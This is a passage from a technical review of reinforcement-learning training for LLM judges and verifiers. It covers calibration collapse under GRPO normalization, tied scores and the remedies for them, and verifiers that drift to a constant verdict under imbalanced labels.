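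The largest FairJudge model still identified some ties correctly. It scored 72.2 on a test set with human labels, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three verdicts. A judge that never calls a tie scores 0 on one verdict, so its average can be at most 66.7. On Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, adding the reinforcement learning stage raised agreement by only 2.7 points, from 68.9% to 71.5%, but average recall by 9.5 points, from 57.4% to 66.9%. This suggests that most of the gain was on the least common verdict, presumably ties, where the reward formula alone would suggest a loss.

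## How the training algorithm can push scores to the extremes

Under a proper scoring rule, a judge earns the highest average reward by reporting the true probability. GRPO, however, trains the judge on advantages, which it computes by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change which score is best, but dividing by the standard deviation can move the best score to an end of the scale.

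### Forecasters that ended at 1% and 99%

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that the training algorithm can push scores to the extremes in models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the outcome that occurred. They compared standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with a version that omits this division and with two other algorithms that don't use it. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the other samples in the group, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) subtracts an estimate from a second network.

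For the first task, which used synthetic data, Bereket and Leskovec assigned 10,000 questions at random to 20 categories and gave each category a rate of "yes" answers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model was only a table of adjustable weights that chose one of 99 tokens, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. When trained with standard GRPO, it ended at 0.01 for categories with a rate below one half and at 0.99 for those above. With the other three algorithms, it settled close to the true rates.

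In the second task, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments. Given a gene and a set of marker genes, it gave a probability from 1% to 99% that suppressing the first gene would strongly affect the cell characteristic the markers describe. Half of the examples were positive, and none of the suppressed genes in the test set appeared in training. Each group had four predictions.

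| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

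The synthetic figures for GRPO are almost exactly what a complete collapse would produce. If true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model reports 0.99 for every rate above one half and 0.01 for every rate below it, the outcome is "yes" in 75% of the cases where it reports 0.99. Its calibration error is then 0.24, and its accuracy and AUROC are both 0.75. The collapse does not lower accuracy, because every prediction is still on the correct side of one half.

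GRPO's clipping rule did not cause its calibration error on the synthetic task. The error was 0.239 with one update per batch, and it stayed there with ten updates, whether the clipping limit was loose or very tight.

In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated the GRPO model at step 180, the best point for the other three algorithms, because they wanted to see where it would converge. Stopping training when the validation reward fell would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

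### Why the division favours confident scores

To see how training can push scores to the extremes, suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being labelled "correct". The judge is trained with the logarithmic reward, and in a group of two samples it gives the answer scores of 0.7 and 0.9.

| Label | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.9, also divided |
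|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Incorrect | 30% | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.549 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.764 | −0.077 | +0.40 |

A score of 0.9 receives 0.251 more reward than a score of 0.7 when the label is "correct" and 1.099 less when it is "incorrect". The label is "correct" 70% of the time, so 0.9 does worse on average (0.7 × 0.251 − 0.3 × 1.099 = −0.154), and the advantages before division preserve this result. Division keeps only the sign of each difference, so a large loss counts no more than a small gain, and the training favors the higher score because it does better 70% of the time. A score of 0.99 would do better than 0.9 equally often, so the scores keep drifting to the top of the scale.

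Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about groups of two in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, although they study rewards for varied answers rather than judges. In larger groups, they found that the effect of the division varied irregularly with group size. In one calculation, the division lowered the final share of the best answer from 0.875 to 0.686 with four samples, left it at 0.81 with six, and lowered it from 0.79 to 0.71 with eight.

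For forecasts scored against a label, the bias persists in large groups. All samples in a group face the same label, so the divisor depends on which label it is. Bereket and Leskovec derive this approximation for the expected advantage of a score s:

p·(r₁(s) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)·(r₀(s) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε)

Here r₁(s) is the reward for s if the label is "correct", μ₁ is the average of that reward over the judge's samples, and σ₁ is its typical standard deviation within a group. The terms with subscript 0 are the same quantities for the label "incorrect". If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the expression would be proportional to the true advantage.

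The divisors become unequal once the samples concentrate away from the middle of the scale. Near 0.7, raising the score by 0.01 gains about 0.014 if the label is "correct" and loses about 0.033 if it is "incorrect". Weighted by their chances of 70% and 30%, the gain and the loss cancel, so 0.7 is the best score. But because the reward changes faster with the score when the label is "incorrect", rewards for that label also vary more within a group. Dividing by this larger spread removes the extra weight of the loss. Only the chances of the two labels then matter, and since "correct" is more likely, training pushes the score above 0.7.

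Squared error has the same problem. Near 0.7, raising the score by 0.01 gains about 0.006 or loses about 0.014, depending on the label, which is again a ratio of 3 to 7. Bereket and Leskovec calculated advantages for this reward and found a similar bias, though they did not train a model on it. They suspected that the bias affects strictly proper rules in general, and simple algebra supports them for closely spaced samples. Every smooth, strictly proper rule for yes-or-no labels has gains and losses in the ratio (1 − s) to s, and the division cancels that ratio. The remaining push is proportional to 2p − 1, the same factor that drives a judge with a 0/1 reward to a constant choice.

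The push is upward for any p above one half, whatever the current score, but it is 20 times weaker at p = 0.51 than at p = 0.7, so scores for borderline answers may still be moderate when training stops. The bias is also small at first if the judge's samples cover the whole scale. Bereket and Leskovec found that the advantages were then almost correct. The advantages favored overconfident scores once the samples clustered around the true probability, and favored them more strongly as the scores became more extreme.

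### More than two possible outcomes

With several outcomes, the distortion need not lead to overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an agent that searches news articles and assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of future events. They prove that subtracting the mean preserves the direction of the expected update. The division, in the limit of large groups, makes the update favour a different set of probabilities:

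target(k) ∝ p(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

Here p(k) is the true probability of outcome k given the evidence the agent has found, and σ(k) is the spread of the agent's rewards when k occurs. The target equals the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal. An invented example with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% shows three possible results, ignoring ε:

| Reward spreads for A, B and C | Target for A, B and C | Effect |
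|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 | 67%, 20%, 13% | Sharper |
| 0.25, 0.20, 0.16 | 42%, 32%, 26% | Flatter |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 | 38%, 46%, 15% | B overtakes A |

Sharpening occurs whenever the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. The target also moves during training because the spreads depend on the agent's current forecasts. With two outcomes and closely spaced forecasts, the target odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true probability is 0.7, the target is also 0.7 when the current forecast is 0.5, but it rises to 0.84 when the forecast is 0.7 and to 0.95 when the forecast is 0.9.

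In the experiments, the division made forecasts overconfident. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without it, using groups of 16 and either a squared-error or a logarithmic reward. The table gives the multi-outcome Brier score, which ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The untrained model scored 0.731.

| Reward | With the division | Without it | Invalid forecasts out of 3,188, with and without |
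|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 and 3 |
| Logarithm | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 and 13 |

Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score of 2. This penalty accounts for roughly half of the difference in the first row but can't explain the difference in the second. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts valid in both versions, the division still significantly worsened the scores, mainly by damaging calibration. The accuracy of the outcome rated most likely did not differ significantly.

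### What carries over to judges

Both studies trained forecasters, so neither directly shows that a judge's scores become extreme. But a verifier that states the probability that an answer is correct has the same mathematical problem if it trains on a proper reward with the division and can't fully determine the label from the answer.

The division has a different effect on a 0/1 reward for a verdict. Swapping the label swaps the ones and zeros but leaves their spread unchanged, so the division doesn't change which verdict is best. With or without it, the best choice is to give the likelier verdict every time, but the division modestly speeds up the judge's move towards doing so. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update for a group with 0/1 rewards is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. For groups of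 eight, the update for a verdict that the judge already gives 90% of the time is then about 45% as large as the update for an evenly split verdict, compared with 36% without the division.

Graded labels reduce the harm. When the samples are close together, dividing a squared-error reward by its spread makes it behave like absolute error, because each label shifts the score towards itself by the same amount, however far away it is. The best score then moves from the mean of the labels to their median, which is from 5.4 to 5 in the earlier example with labels of 2, 5 and 9. The score reaches an end of the scale only if at least half of the labels are at that end.

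Additional reward terms also weaken the bias. Suppose a judge scores two answers and its reward is the sum of a logarithmic reward for each. The spread of the total then includes variation from the second answer's score, which doesn't depend on the first answer's label. If the two scores vary independently and by equal amounts, the first around 0.7 and the second around 0.5, the net upward push on the first score falls from 0.40 to 0.15.

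### Extreme ratings under squared error

The division could plausibly have caused the extreme ratings that Garg and colleagues attributed to squared error when they chose a logarithmic reward for their verifier. They used GRPO, through the open-source library VeRL, with 16 judgments per prompt and one update per batch. The standard algorithm includes the division, but they do not state whether they kept it.

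The division could explain extreme ratings under squared error, but it should have affected the logarithmic reward too. Summing the rewards for two solutions would have weakened the bias in both cases without removing it. Yet the verifier trained on the logarithmic reward used more of the scale than the untrained model, and its ratings matched the observed share of correct solutions more closely. So the division alone can't explain why the two rewards led to different ratings.

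The logarithmic reward also does not penalize overconfidence much more heavily than squared error after adjusting for its larger range. For a solution with a 70% chance of being correct, a rating of 10 lowers the expected reward by 0.09 under squared error (9% of that reward's full range) and by 0.15 under the clamped logarithm (7% of its range).

The verifier's initial ratings may matter more. Before training, it gave most solutions a 10, and only about half of those were correct. For an incorrect solution rated 10, lowering the rating initially raises the clamped logarithmic reward four times as fast as the squared-error reward. Without the division, a verifier trained on squared error could therefore keep giving ratings near 10 for longer, and its extreme ratings would be left over from before training. Some extreme ratings may also have been accurate.

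Garg and colleagues report no results from a verifier trained on squared error, so their remark is weak evidence that the reward causes extreme ratings. Training the same verifier on both rewards, each with and without the division, would show whether the reward or the division is responsible. If the division is the cause, extreme ratings should appear under both rewards and disappear when the division is removed.

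### Whether to keep the division

The case for dropping the division is strong when a judge is meant to output probabilities. Two studies with different models and tasks found that dropping it greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained without the division to avoid amplifying small calibration differences.

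Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also gives more weight to prompts that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, as Bay and Yearick show for 0/1 rewards. Using success rates from 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that such prompts' share of the training signal rises from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training run, the extra weight helped on the hardest prompts, where the version without the division stalled. For a judge, however, the hardest examples may include wrong labels. If one verdict in eight matches a wrong label, that verdict's advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it.

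The best evidence for keeping the division is that it can speed up learning. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) interpret the division as an adaptive step size, which is smaller for prompts where the learning problem is more sharply curved. They prove that it speeds up convergence for 0/1 rewards under restrictive assumptions, including that each prompt has a single correct answer and that prompts do not interfere with each other. In mathematics training, the division improved results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. These tasks have definite answers, so the results do not show whether the division is safe for a judge that must express uncertainty.

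Dropping the division can also disrupt training when the reward has several terms. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model learned to call software tools and earned separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, 76.33% of its outputs had the correct format with the division, and none did without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 30.18% with the division and 29.26% without it. Judges often have format rewards too, but dropping the division doesn't always cause this failure. Ye and colleagues trained without it and obtained almost entirely valid forecasts. Their reward gave unusable outputs the worst forecasting score and an additional format penalty.

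*GDPO* addresses this by normalizing each reward separately, which raised correct formatting to 80.66% and accuracy to 32.81%. For a judge trained with a proper scoring rule, this would not remove the bias, because the scoring reward would still be divided by a spread that depends on the label. It could strengthen the bias, because the other rewards would no longer dilute the label's effect on the spread.

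Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would largely avoid the bias, because gains and losses under both labels would be divided by the same number. Ge and colleagues tested such a version. It did worse than the usual division in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the difference was not statistically detectable in the 7-billion-parameter model.

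## Tied scores and coarse scales

A judge that avoids the ends of the scale can still give the same score to answers of different quality. Most causes of such ties also affect judges that are only prompted, not trained, so the remedies are largely the same. But some remedies rely on the judge's probabilities and could stop working if training makes the judge too certain of its verdicts.

### Few values, used unevenly

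Suppose two scores come independently from the same distribution, and f(k) is the share of scores equal to k. The chance of a tie is then

tie rate = Σ f(k)²

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, that scored answers to 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Three of the four answers to each prompt came from one 70-billion-parameter model and the fourth from a larger one. The judge used about 20 values and gave tied scores to 66.5% of pairs, whereas 20 equally common values would produce ties in only 5%. The reference labels tied on 16.1% of pairs, so some of the judge's ties were justified, but most were not.

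Part of the reason is that differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, so answers to the same prompt tended to get the same score. The number of possible scores matters less. Landesberg simulated choosing the best of several answers and measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge's pick achieves. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five.

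*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges, including three fine-tuned for judging. Scores clustered near the top. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. All 12 judges gave tied scores less often on this scale than on a 5-point one, but the extra decisions varied in quality. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with GPT-4's preference, tied, or disagreed.

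| Judge | 5-point scale: agreed, tied, disagreed | 10-point scale: agreed, tied, disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1%, 42.5%, 7.4% | 61.2%, 27.1%, 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0%, 43.8%, 6.2% | 56.4%, 34.0%, 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5%, 42.8%, 24.7% | 42.6%, 22.9%, 34.5% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9%, 69.0%, 14.1% | 34.3%, 33.8%, 31.9% |

On the finer scale, most of Llama 70B's extra decisions agreed with GPT-4. Those of Llama 8B and InternLM2.5 agreed about half the time, as random guesses would. A lower tie rate is therefore an improvement only if the judge can tell the answers apart.

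A finer scale doesn't help if the judge doesn't use the additional numbers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a scale from 1 to 9 with one from 1 to 99, using each judge's most likely score for each answer. With the finer scale, the tie rate fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

Checklists produce ties because K equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only K + 1 totals. If two answers each have an 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, independently of one another, they tie 22% of the time. At 95%, they tie 46% of the time, so ties become more common as answers improve. When Jiang and colleagues averaged their judge's true-or-false verdicts, 140 of 488 pairs tied on one benchmark and 115 of 444 on another.

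### Reasoning that settles the score

Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a score, and that reasoning may leave little doubt about what the score will be. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the probabilities of all possible score tokens with and without short reasoning beforehand. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores from 0.103 to 0.039 and of Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.101 to 0.060. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

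These figures describe the doubt that remains after one particular piece of reasoning. If the judge grades the same answer again, it may reason differently and reach another score. The total variance has two parts:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | reasoning)] + Var(E[score | reasoning])

When a judge model reasons before it scores, the token probabilities for the score measure only the uncertainty that remains after the reasoning is written. The reasoning can also differ from one run to the next and change the score, and only repeated judgments measure that variation. A narrow token distribution therefore doesn't imply that repeated judgments agree.

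In practice, a judge's repeated ratings of the same answer often disagree. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten ratings of each answer. For the most consistent judges, 70–80% of the ratings matched the most common one, compared with only 40–50% for the least consistent. A judge can also have both frequent ties and unstable scores, for example if it switches between 7 and 8 for nearly every answer.

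### J1's ties before and after training

J1 is the clearest case of a judge whose tie rate is known both before and after reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues tested its pointwise version, which can give 101 scores, on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. PPE Correctness has answer pairs from tasks with checkable results, and JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs. The table adds the share of pairs that J1 put in the wrong order, which is what remains after correct orders and ties, and its accuracy on untied pairs.

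| Pointwise judge | Benchmark | Right order | Tied | Wrong order | Accuracy on untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | PPE Correctness | 42.9% | 25.1% | 32.0% | 57.3% |
| 8B, trained | PPE Correctness | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 59.4% |
| 70B, trained | PPE Correctness | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 75.3% |
| 8B, untrained | JudgeBench | 46.3% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| 8B, trained | JudgeBench | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 62.7% |
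| 70B, trained | JudgeBench | 60.0% | 16.6% | 23.4% | 71.9% |

Training cut the smaller judge's ties by more than half on both benchmarks. The share of pairs it ordered correctly rose by about 11 points, mostly because it now decided pairs it had previously tied. With half credit for ties, the gains shrink to 3 points on PPE Correctness and 2 on JudgeBench. The new decisions were still better than guesses. If the judge's other verdicts had stayed the same, it would have got 69% of the newly decided pairs right on PPE Correctness and 60% on JudgeBench.

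The larger trained judge was more accurate than the smaller one but gave tied scores more often. Whitehouse and colleagues give no figures for an untrained 70B pointwise judge, so the effect of training on the larger judge's tie rate is unknown.

A judge can produce fewer ties without using a finer scale. J1's pairwise judge with scores, for example, used fewer distinct values than the pointwise judge. A judge that sees both answers can avoid a tie with only two values, such as 4 and 8, but if it uses only those values to score eight answers in separate pairs, many of the answers will have the same score.

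Both judges in this comparison were trained, and they saw different inputs, so it does not show that training made either scale coarser. An ordering reward could make a scale coarser by favouring wide gaps and extreme scores, but that effect is only predicted, whereas the drop in ties from training was measured.

### Averaging several judgments

The simplest remedy for ties is to grade each answer several times and average the scores. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of giving one answer an 8 and a 40% chance of giving a better answer an 8, and otherwise gives each a 7. Both answers get a 7 if the judge always outputs its most likely score, but if its scores are sampled many times, the averages will be close to 7.2 and 7.4.

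| Score used | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One sample | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Average of 5 samples | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| Average of 32 samples | 95% | 2% | 3% |

Averaging 32 judgments per answer raised the share of pairs that J1 ordered correctly on PPE Correctness from 53.8% to 60.7% for the 8B pointwise judge and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the 70B one. Ties count as misses here, so breaking them at random would have produced about 70% of each gain. The rest of the gain shows that averaging also added information about quality. The averaged 70B judge beat the 70B pairwise judge, which reached 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 verdicts.

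Landesberg found a smaller benefit. With one score per answer, the highest score was tied for 99% of 500 prompts. Averaging five scores per answer reduced this to 29%, but the judge's accuracy in choosing the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Repeated grading takes more compute. If the judge grades each answer 32 times, a group of eight answers needs 256 judgments instead of 8. Landesberg used fewer judgments by scoring every answer once and then rescoring only the two leading answers when they were close. In a simulation on the same data, this reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judgments per prompt, compared with 20 judgments for full averaging of four answers.

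### Reading the probabilities of the scores

If the judge writes its score without reasoning first, the developer can calculate the average score from its token probabilities instead of estimating it from repeated judgments. Liu, Yu and colleagues used the same probability-weighted average as a reward for their policies. In the example above, this gives 7.2 and 7.4 from one judgment each, so the answers no longer tie. Wang and colleagues compared this average with the most likely score on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences. The figures are accuracies for pointwise judges, with half credit for ties.

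| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Average score, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Average score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Using the average score instead of the most likely one helped more when the judges did not reason, as expected if reasoning narrows the distribution of scores. Ties explain nearly all of the improvement. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the average put 69% of these in the right order. Since a tie earns half credit, this adds 6.7 points, close to the observed gain of 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 points, and the observed gain was 4.0.

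This method requires no extra judgments, but it requires access to token probabilities and fails for some judges. Girrbach and colleagues compared judges' rankings of 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with a stronger model's rankings. Using the average instead of a written 10-point rating raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama-3.3 70B, but lowered it from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B.

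A linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the point where the model would write the score, could still recover useful scores from Qwen3 14B. The probe's rank correlation was 0.46 when it was trained on labelled answer pairs from the same dataset as the test prompts, and 0.37 when it was trained on pairs of answers by strong and weak models. The method adds a training step, and its benefit depends on the training data.

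Older reward models with a numeric output layer rarely produce ties, but they can still be inaccurate. *IdeaReward* tested four general-purpose models of this kind on pairs of research ideas, with preferences taken from peer reviews. The models ordered 48–52% of the pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model prompted to act as a judge, ordered 62.8% correctly.

### Keeping checklist scores continuous

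Probabilities can also replace the yes-or-no verdicts in a checklist. Suppose the judge's log-odds of "yes" for three criteria are 6, 2 and −1 for one answer and 5, 0.5 and −6 for another. With yes-or-no verdicts, both answers meet two criteria and tie. The average probability of "yes" is 0.72 for the first answer and 0.54 for the second, because the second has a lower probability on every criterion.

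Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how much this matters for prompted judges. For each prompt, they checked whether the scores ranked all the answers by how many criteria each truly met. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a fully correct ranking on two datasets.

| Score for each criterion | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
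|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 62.8 | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6 | 85.1 | 13.5 | 36.1 |
| Log-odds | 75.3 | 84.9 | 14.9 | 37.0 |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.2 | 85.4 | 16.1 | 42.1 |

The test counts a whole ranking as wrong if it contains a single tie or reversal between answers that should differ, which partly explains why yes-or-no scores did so badly. Mistral-7B's yes-or-no scores still ordered 74.1% of individual pairs on PointRubric correctly, compared with 93.5% for its log-odds.

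Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one criterion with an extreme value can outweigh several others. For Mistral-7B, meeting a criterion raised the log-odds by 22 on average, but the increase varied widely between criteria. To limit the influence of extreme values, Fan and colleagues split all the log-odds for a prompt into a low and a high cluster and clipped values beyond the two cluster medians.

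The choice of judge score also affected policy training. When Mistral-7B was trained on writing prompts with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, its score on a writing benchmark, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with log-odds, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped log-odds. Log-odds and probabilities had ranked answers almost equally well with this judge, so the difference in training suggests that the size of the gaps between scores matters too, even when there are few ties. Clipping adds almost no computation, but like the other continuous scores, it requires access to the judge's probabilities.

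### Comparing answers directly

A pairwise judge has to look for a difference between two answers, which can reveal preferences that separate scores hide. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs with the same GPT-5 judge. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while direct comparison tied on only 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs that had tied scores but a clear preference in the reference labels, so the judge could distinguish many of the answers it had scored equally.

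The advantage did not carry over reliably to choosing among four answers. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, pairwise comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons. In smaller tests with complete sets, recovery was lower with pairwise comparisons than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, and the number of pairs grows from 6 for four answers to 28 for eight.

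Position bias can also produce a verdict when a pairwise judge can't separate two answers. The 70B pairwise version of J1 changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs when the answers swapped places, while the pointwise version tied on 13.7%. The difference was larger for the 8B judges. If a developer runs both orders and treats conflicting verdicts as ties, the pairwise judge leaves more pairs undecided than the pointwise one.

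Using the judge's probabilities helps here as well. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare answers in both orders, with a tie as a third option. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they chose the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing. Both methods need two judgments per pair, but averaging first takes into account that the judge often gives its verdict a higher probability in one order than in the other.

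### When training has sharpened the verdict

Continuous scores are useful only if the judge's probabilities still separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Under a 0/1 reward, a judge that maximizes expected reward gives the more likely verdict with probability 1 in both kinds of case, so its probabilities would not distinguish them. A judge whose probabilities have not quite reached 1 may still have different log-odds for the two.

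Consider a simplified judge that gives verdicts without reasoning and whose log-odds for each answer change independently. Let z be the log-odds of the likelier verdict, x its probability, and p the chance that it matches the label. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes z at the rate (2p − 1)·x·(1 − x). Once x is close to 1, the solution is approximately

z ≈ ln((2p − 1)·t)

where t is the amount of training. For p = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the log-odds then differ by ln 4, or about 1.4, however long training continues. The probabilities move ever closer together, from 0.9988 and 0.9950 at t = 1,000 to 0.9999 and 0.9995 at t = 10,000. A ranking by log-odds would still work, but the probabilities would be of little use as estimates of confidence. Software that stores probabilities in single precision also rounds them to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, which creates new ties.

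Prompted judges can also rank answers well without being well calibrated. Girrbach and colleagues asked four judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. These probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, yet they ordered 74–78% of pairs correctly on average, the same range as the judges' 10-point ratings. But they matched the reference ratings less well. Selene's probabilities, for example, had an average correlation of 0.52 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.63 for its 10-point ratings.

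Landesberg found that token probabilities were also overconfident in pairwise comparisons. When GPT-5 gave answer A an average probability of 98%, A was better in 61% of cases. Asking the judge to state a probability reduced the average calibration error from 0.27 to 0.12.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the probability margins between "true" and "false" from a judge trained by reinforcement learning could order pairs that tied under true-or-false verdicts. On InfoBench, the margins ordered 98 of 140 tied pairs correctly, compared with 63 for random values. On IFBench, they did little better than random values, ordering 68 of 115 pairs correctly compared with 67.

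This judge may also be a favourable case, because its training reward depended on the margins themselves and so encouraged informative margins, whereas a reward based only on final verdicts does not. Jiang and colleagues do not report how well the margins resolved ties before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training made them more or less useful.

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict's probability may not reflect how unsure the judge is, because the uncertainty lies in which reasoning it produces. Averaging improved J1's results, which shows that its judgments still varied after training and that this variation carried information about quality. Averaging over several pieces of reasoning can therefore reveal differences that the token probabilities after any one of them do not, but it requires more judgments.

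## Verifiers that learn to give every answer the same verdict

If a verifier trains on the basic 0/1 reward and 75% of the answers in its training data are wrong, it can earn 0.75 on average by outputting "wrong" every time. A verifier that correctly judges 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones earns only 0.70.

Giving every answer the same verdict can even earn the most reward possible with the evidence available. Suppose the only evidence is whether an answer looks right or wrong, and this clue is accurate 70% of the time. If 250 of 1,000 answers are correct, 175 correct answers and 225 wrong ones will look right. An answer that looks right is therefore still more likely to be wrong, so rejecting it earns more. Following the clue earns more only if its accuracy exceeds 75%, the share of the more common label. A verifier with stronger evidence about some answers should still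 accept those for which the evidence favours "correct" by more than 3 to 1.

### From a bias to a constant verdict

Training can push a verifier towards the common label before it learns to tell the answers apart. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Each training example pushes the model towards the verdict that earns more reward on that example, with a strength proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of one of the two verdicts. In one of their models, an update on one example moved the verdict on examples of both classes almost equally, as if all examples shared one bias. If a verifier behaves this way and its data contain three wrong answers for every correct one, the net push is towards "wrong".

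The table shows how such a bias affects a verifier that initially has a 70% chance of judging each answer correctly. In each row, the bias adds the same amount to the verifier's log-odds of "wrong" for every answer. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two middle columns.

| Added log-odds | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
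| 1 | 86% | 46% | 76% | 66% |
| 1.6 | 92% | 32% | 77% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 10% | 76% | 54% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |

Without the division, the drift stops near 1.6, where the average reward peaks. With the division, each push is proportional to the square root of h(1 − h), and the push towards "wrong" stays larger however far the bias moves, so the verifier drifts all the way to a constant verdict. At this mix of labels, any verifier that starts below 75% accuracy with the division, or below about 63% without it, reaches a constant verdict. The calculation leaves out whatever the verifier learns about the answers in the meantime, which could prevent this.

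Once the verifier has settled on one verdict, further training can do little to change it, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose samples all earn the same reward. If the verifier answers "wrong" with 99% probability, 85% of groups of 16 judgments will be all "wrong", and at 99.9% probability, 98% will be. An occasional "correct" doesn't reliably help either, since it earns a reward on one answer in four and a penalty on the other three.

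A model that gives the same verdict every time may still distinguish between the cases internally. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models to decide whether a statement follows from given rules, and rewarded them for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. Ten models trained from the same starting point came to give that answer almost every time. A linear probe that the researchers had fitted to the activations before training still separated derivable statements from underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

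### Verifiers that followed the common label

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report the clearest observation of this problem in *Critique to Verify*. They trained a mathematics verifier called Mirror-Verifier. They collected solutions that another model had produced during its training, and had a small model critique them with access to the reference solutions. They fine-tuned the verifier on the critiques that reached the right verdict, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 when its final "True" or "False" was correct and 0 otherwise.

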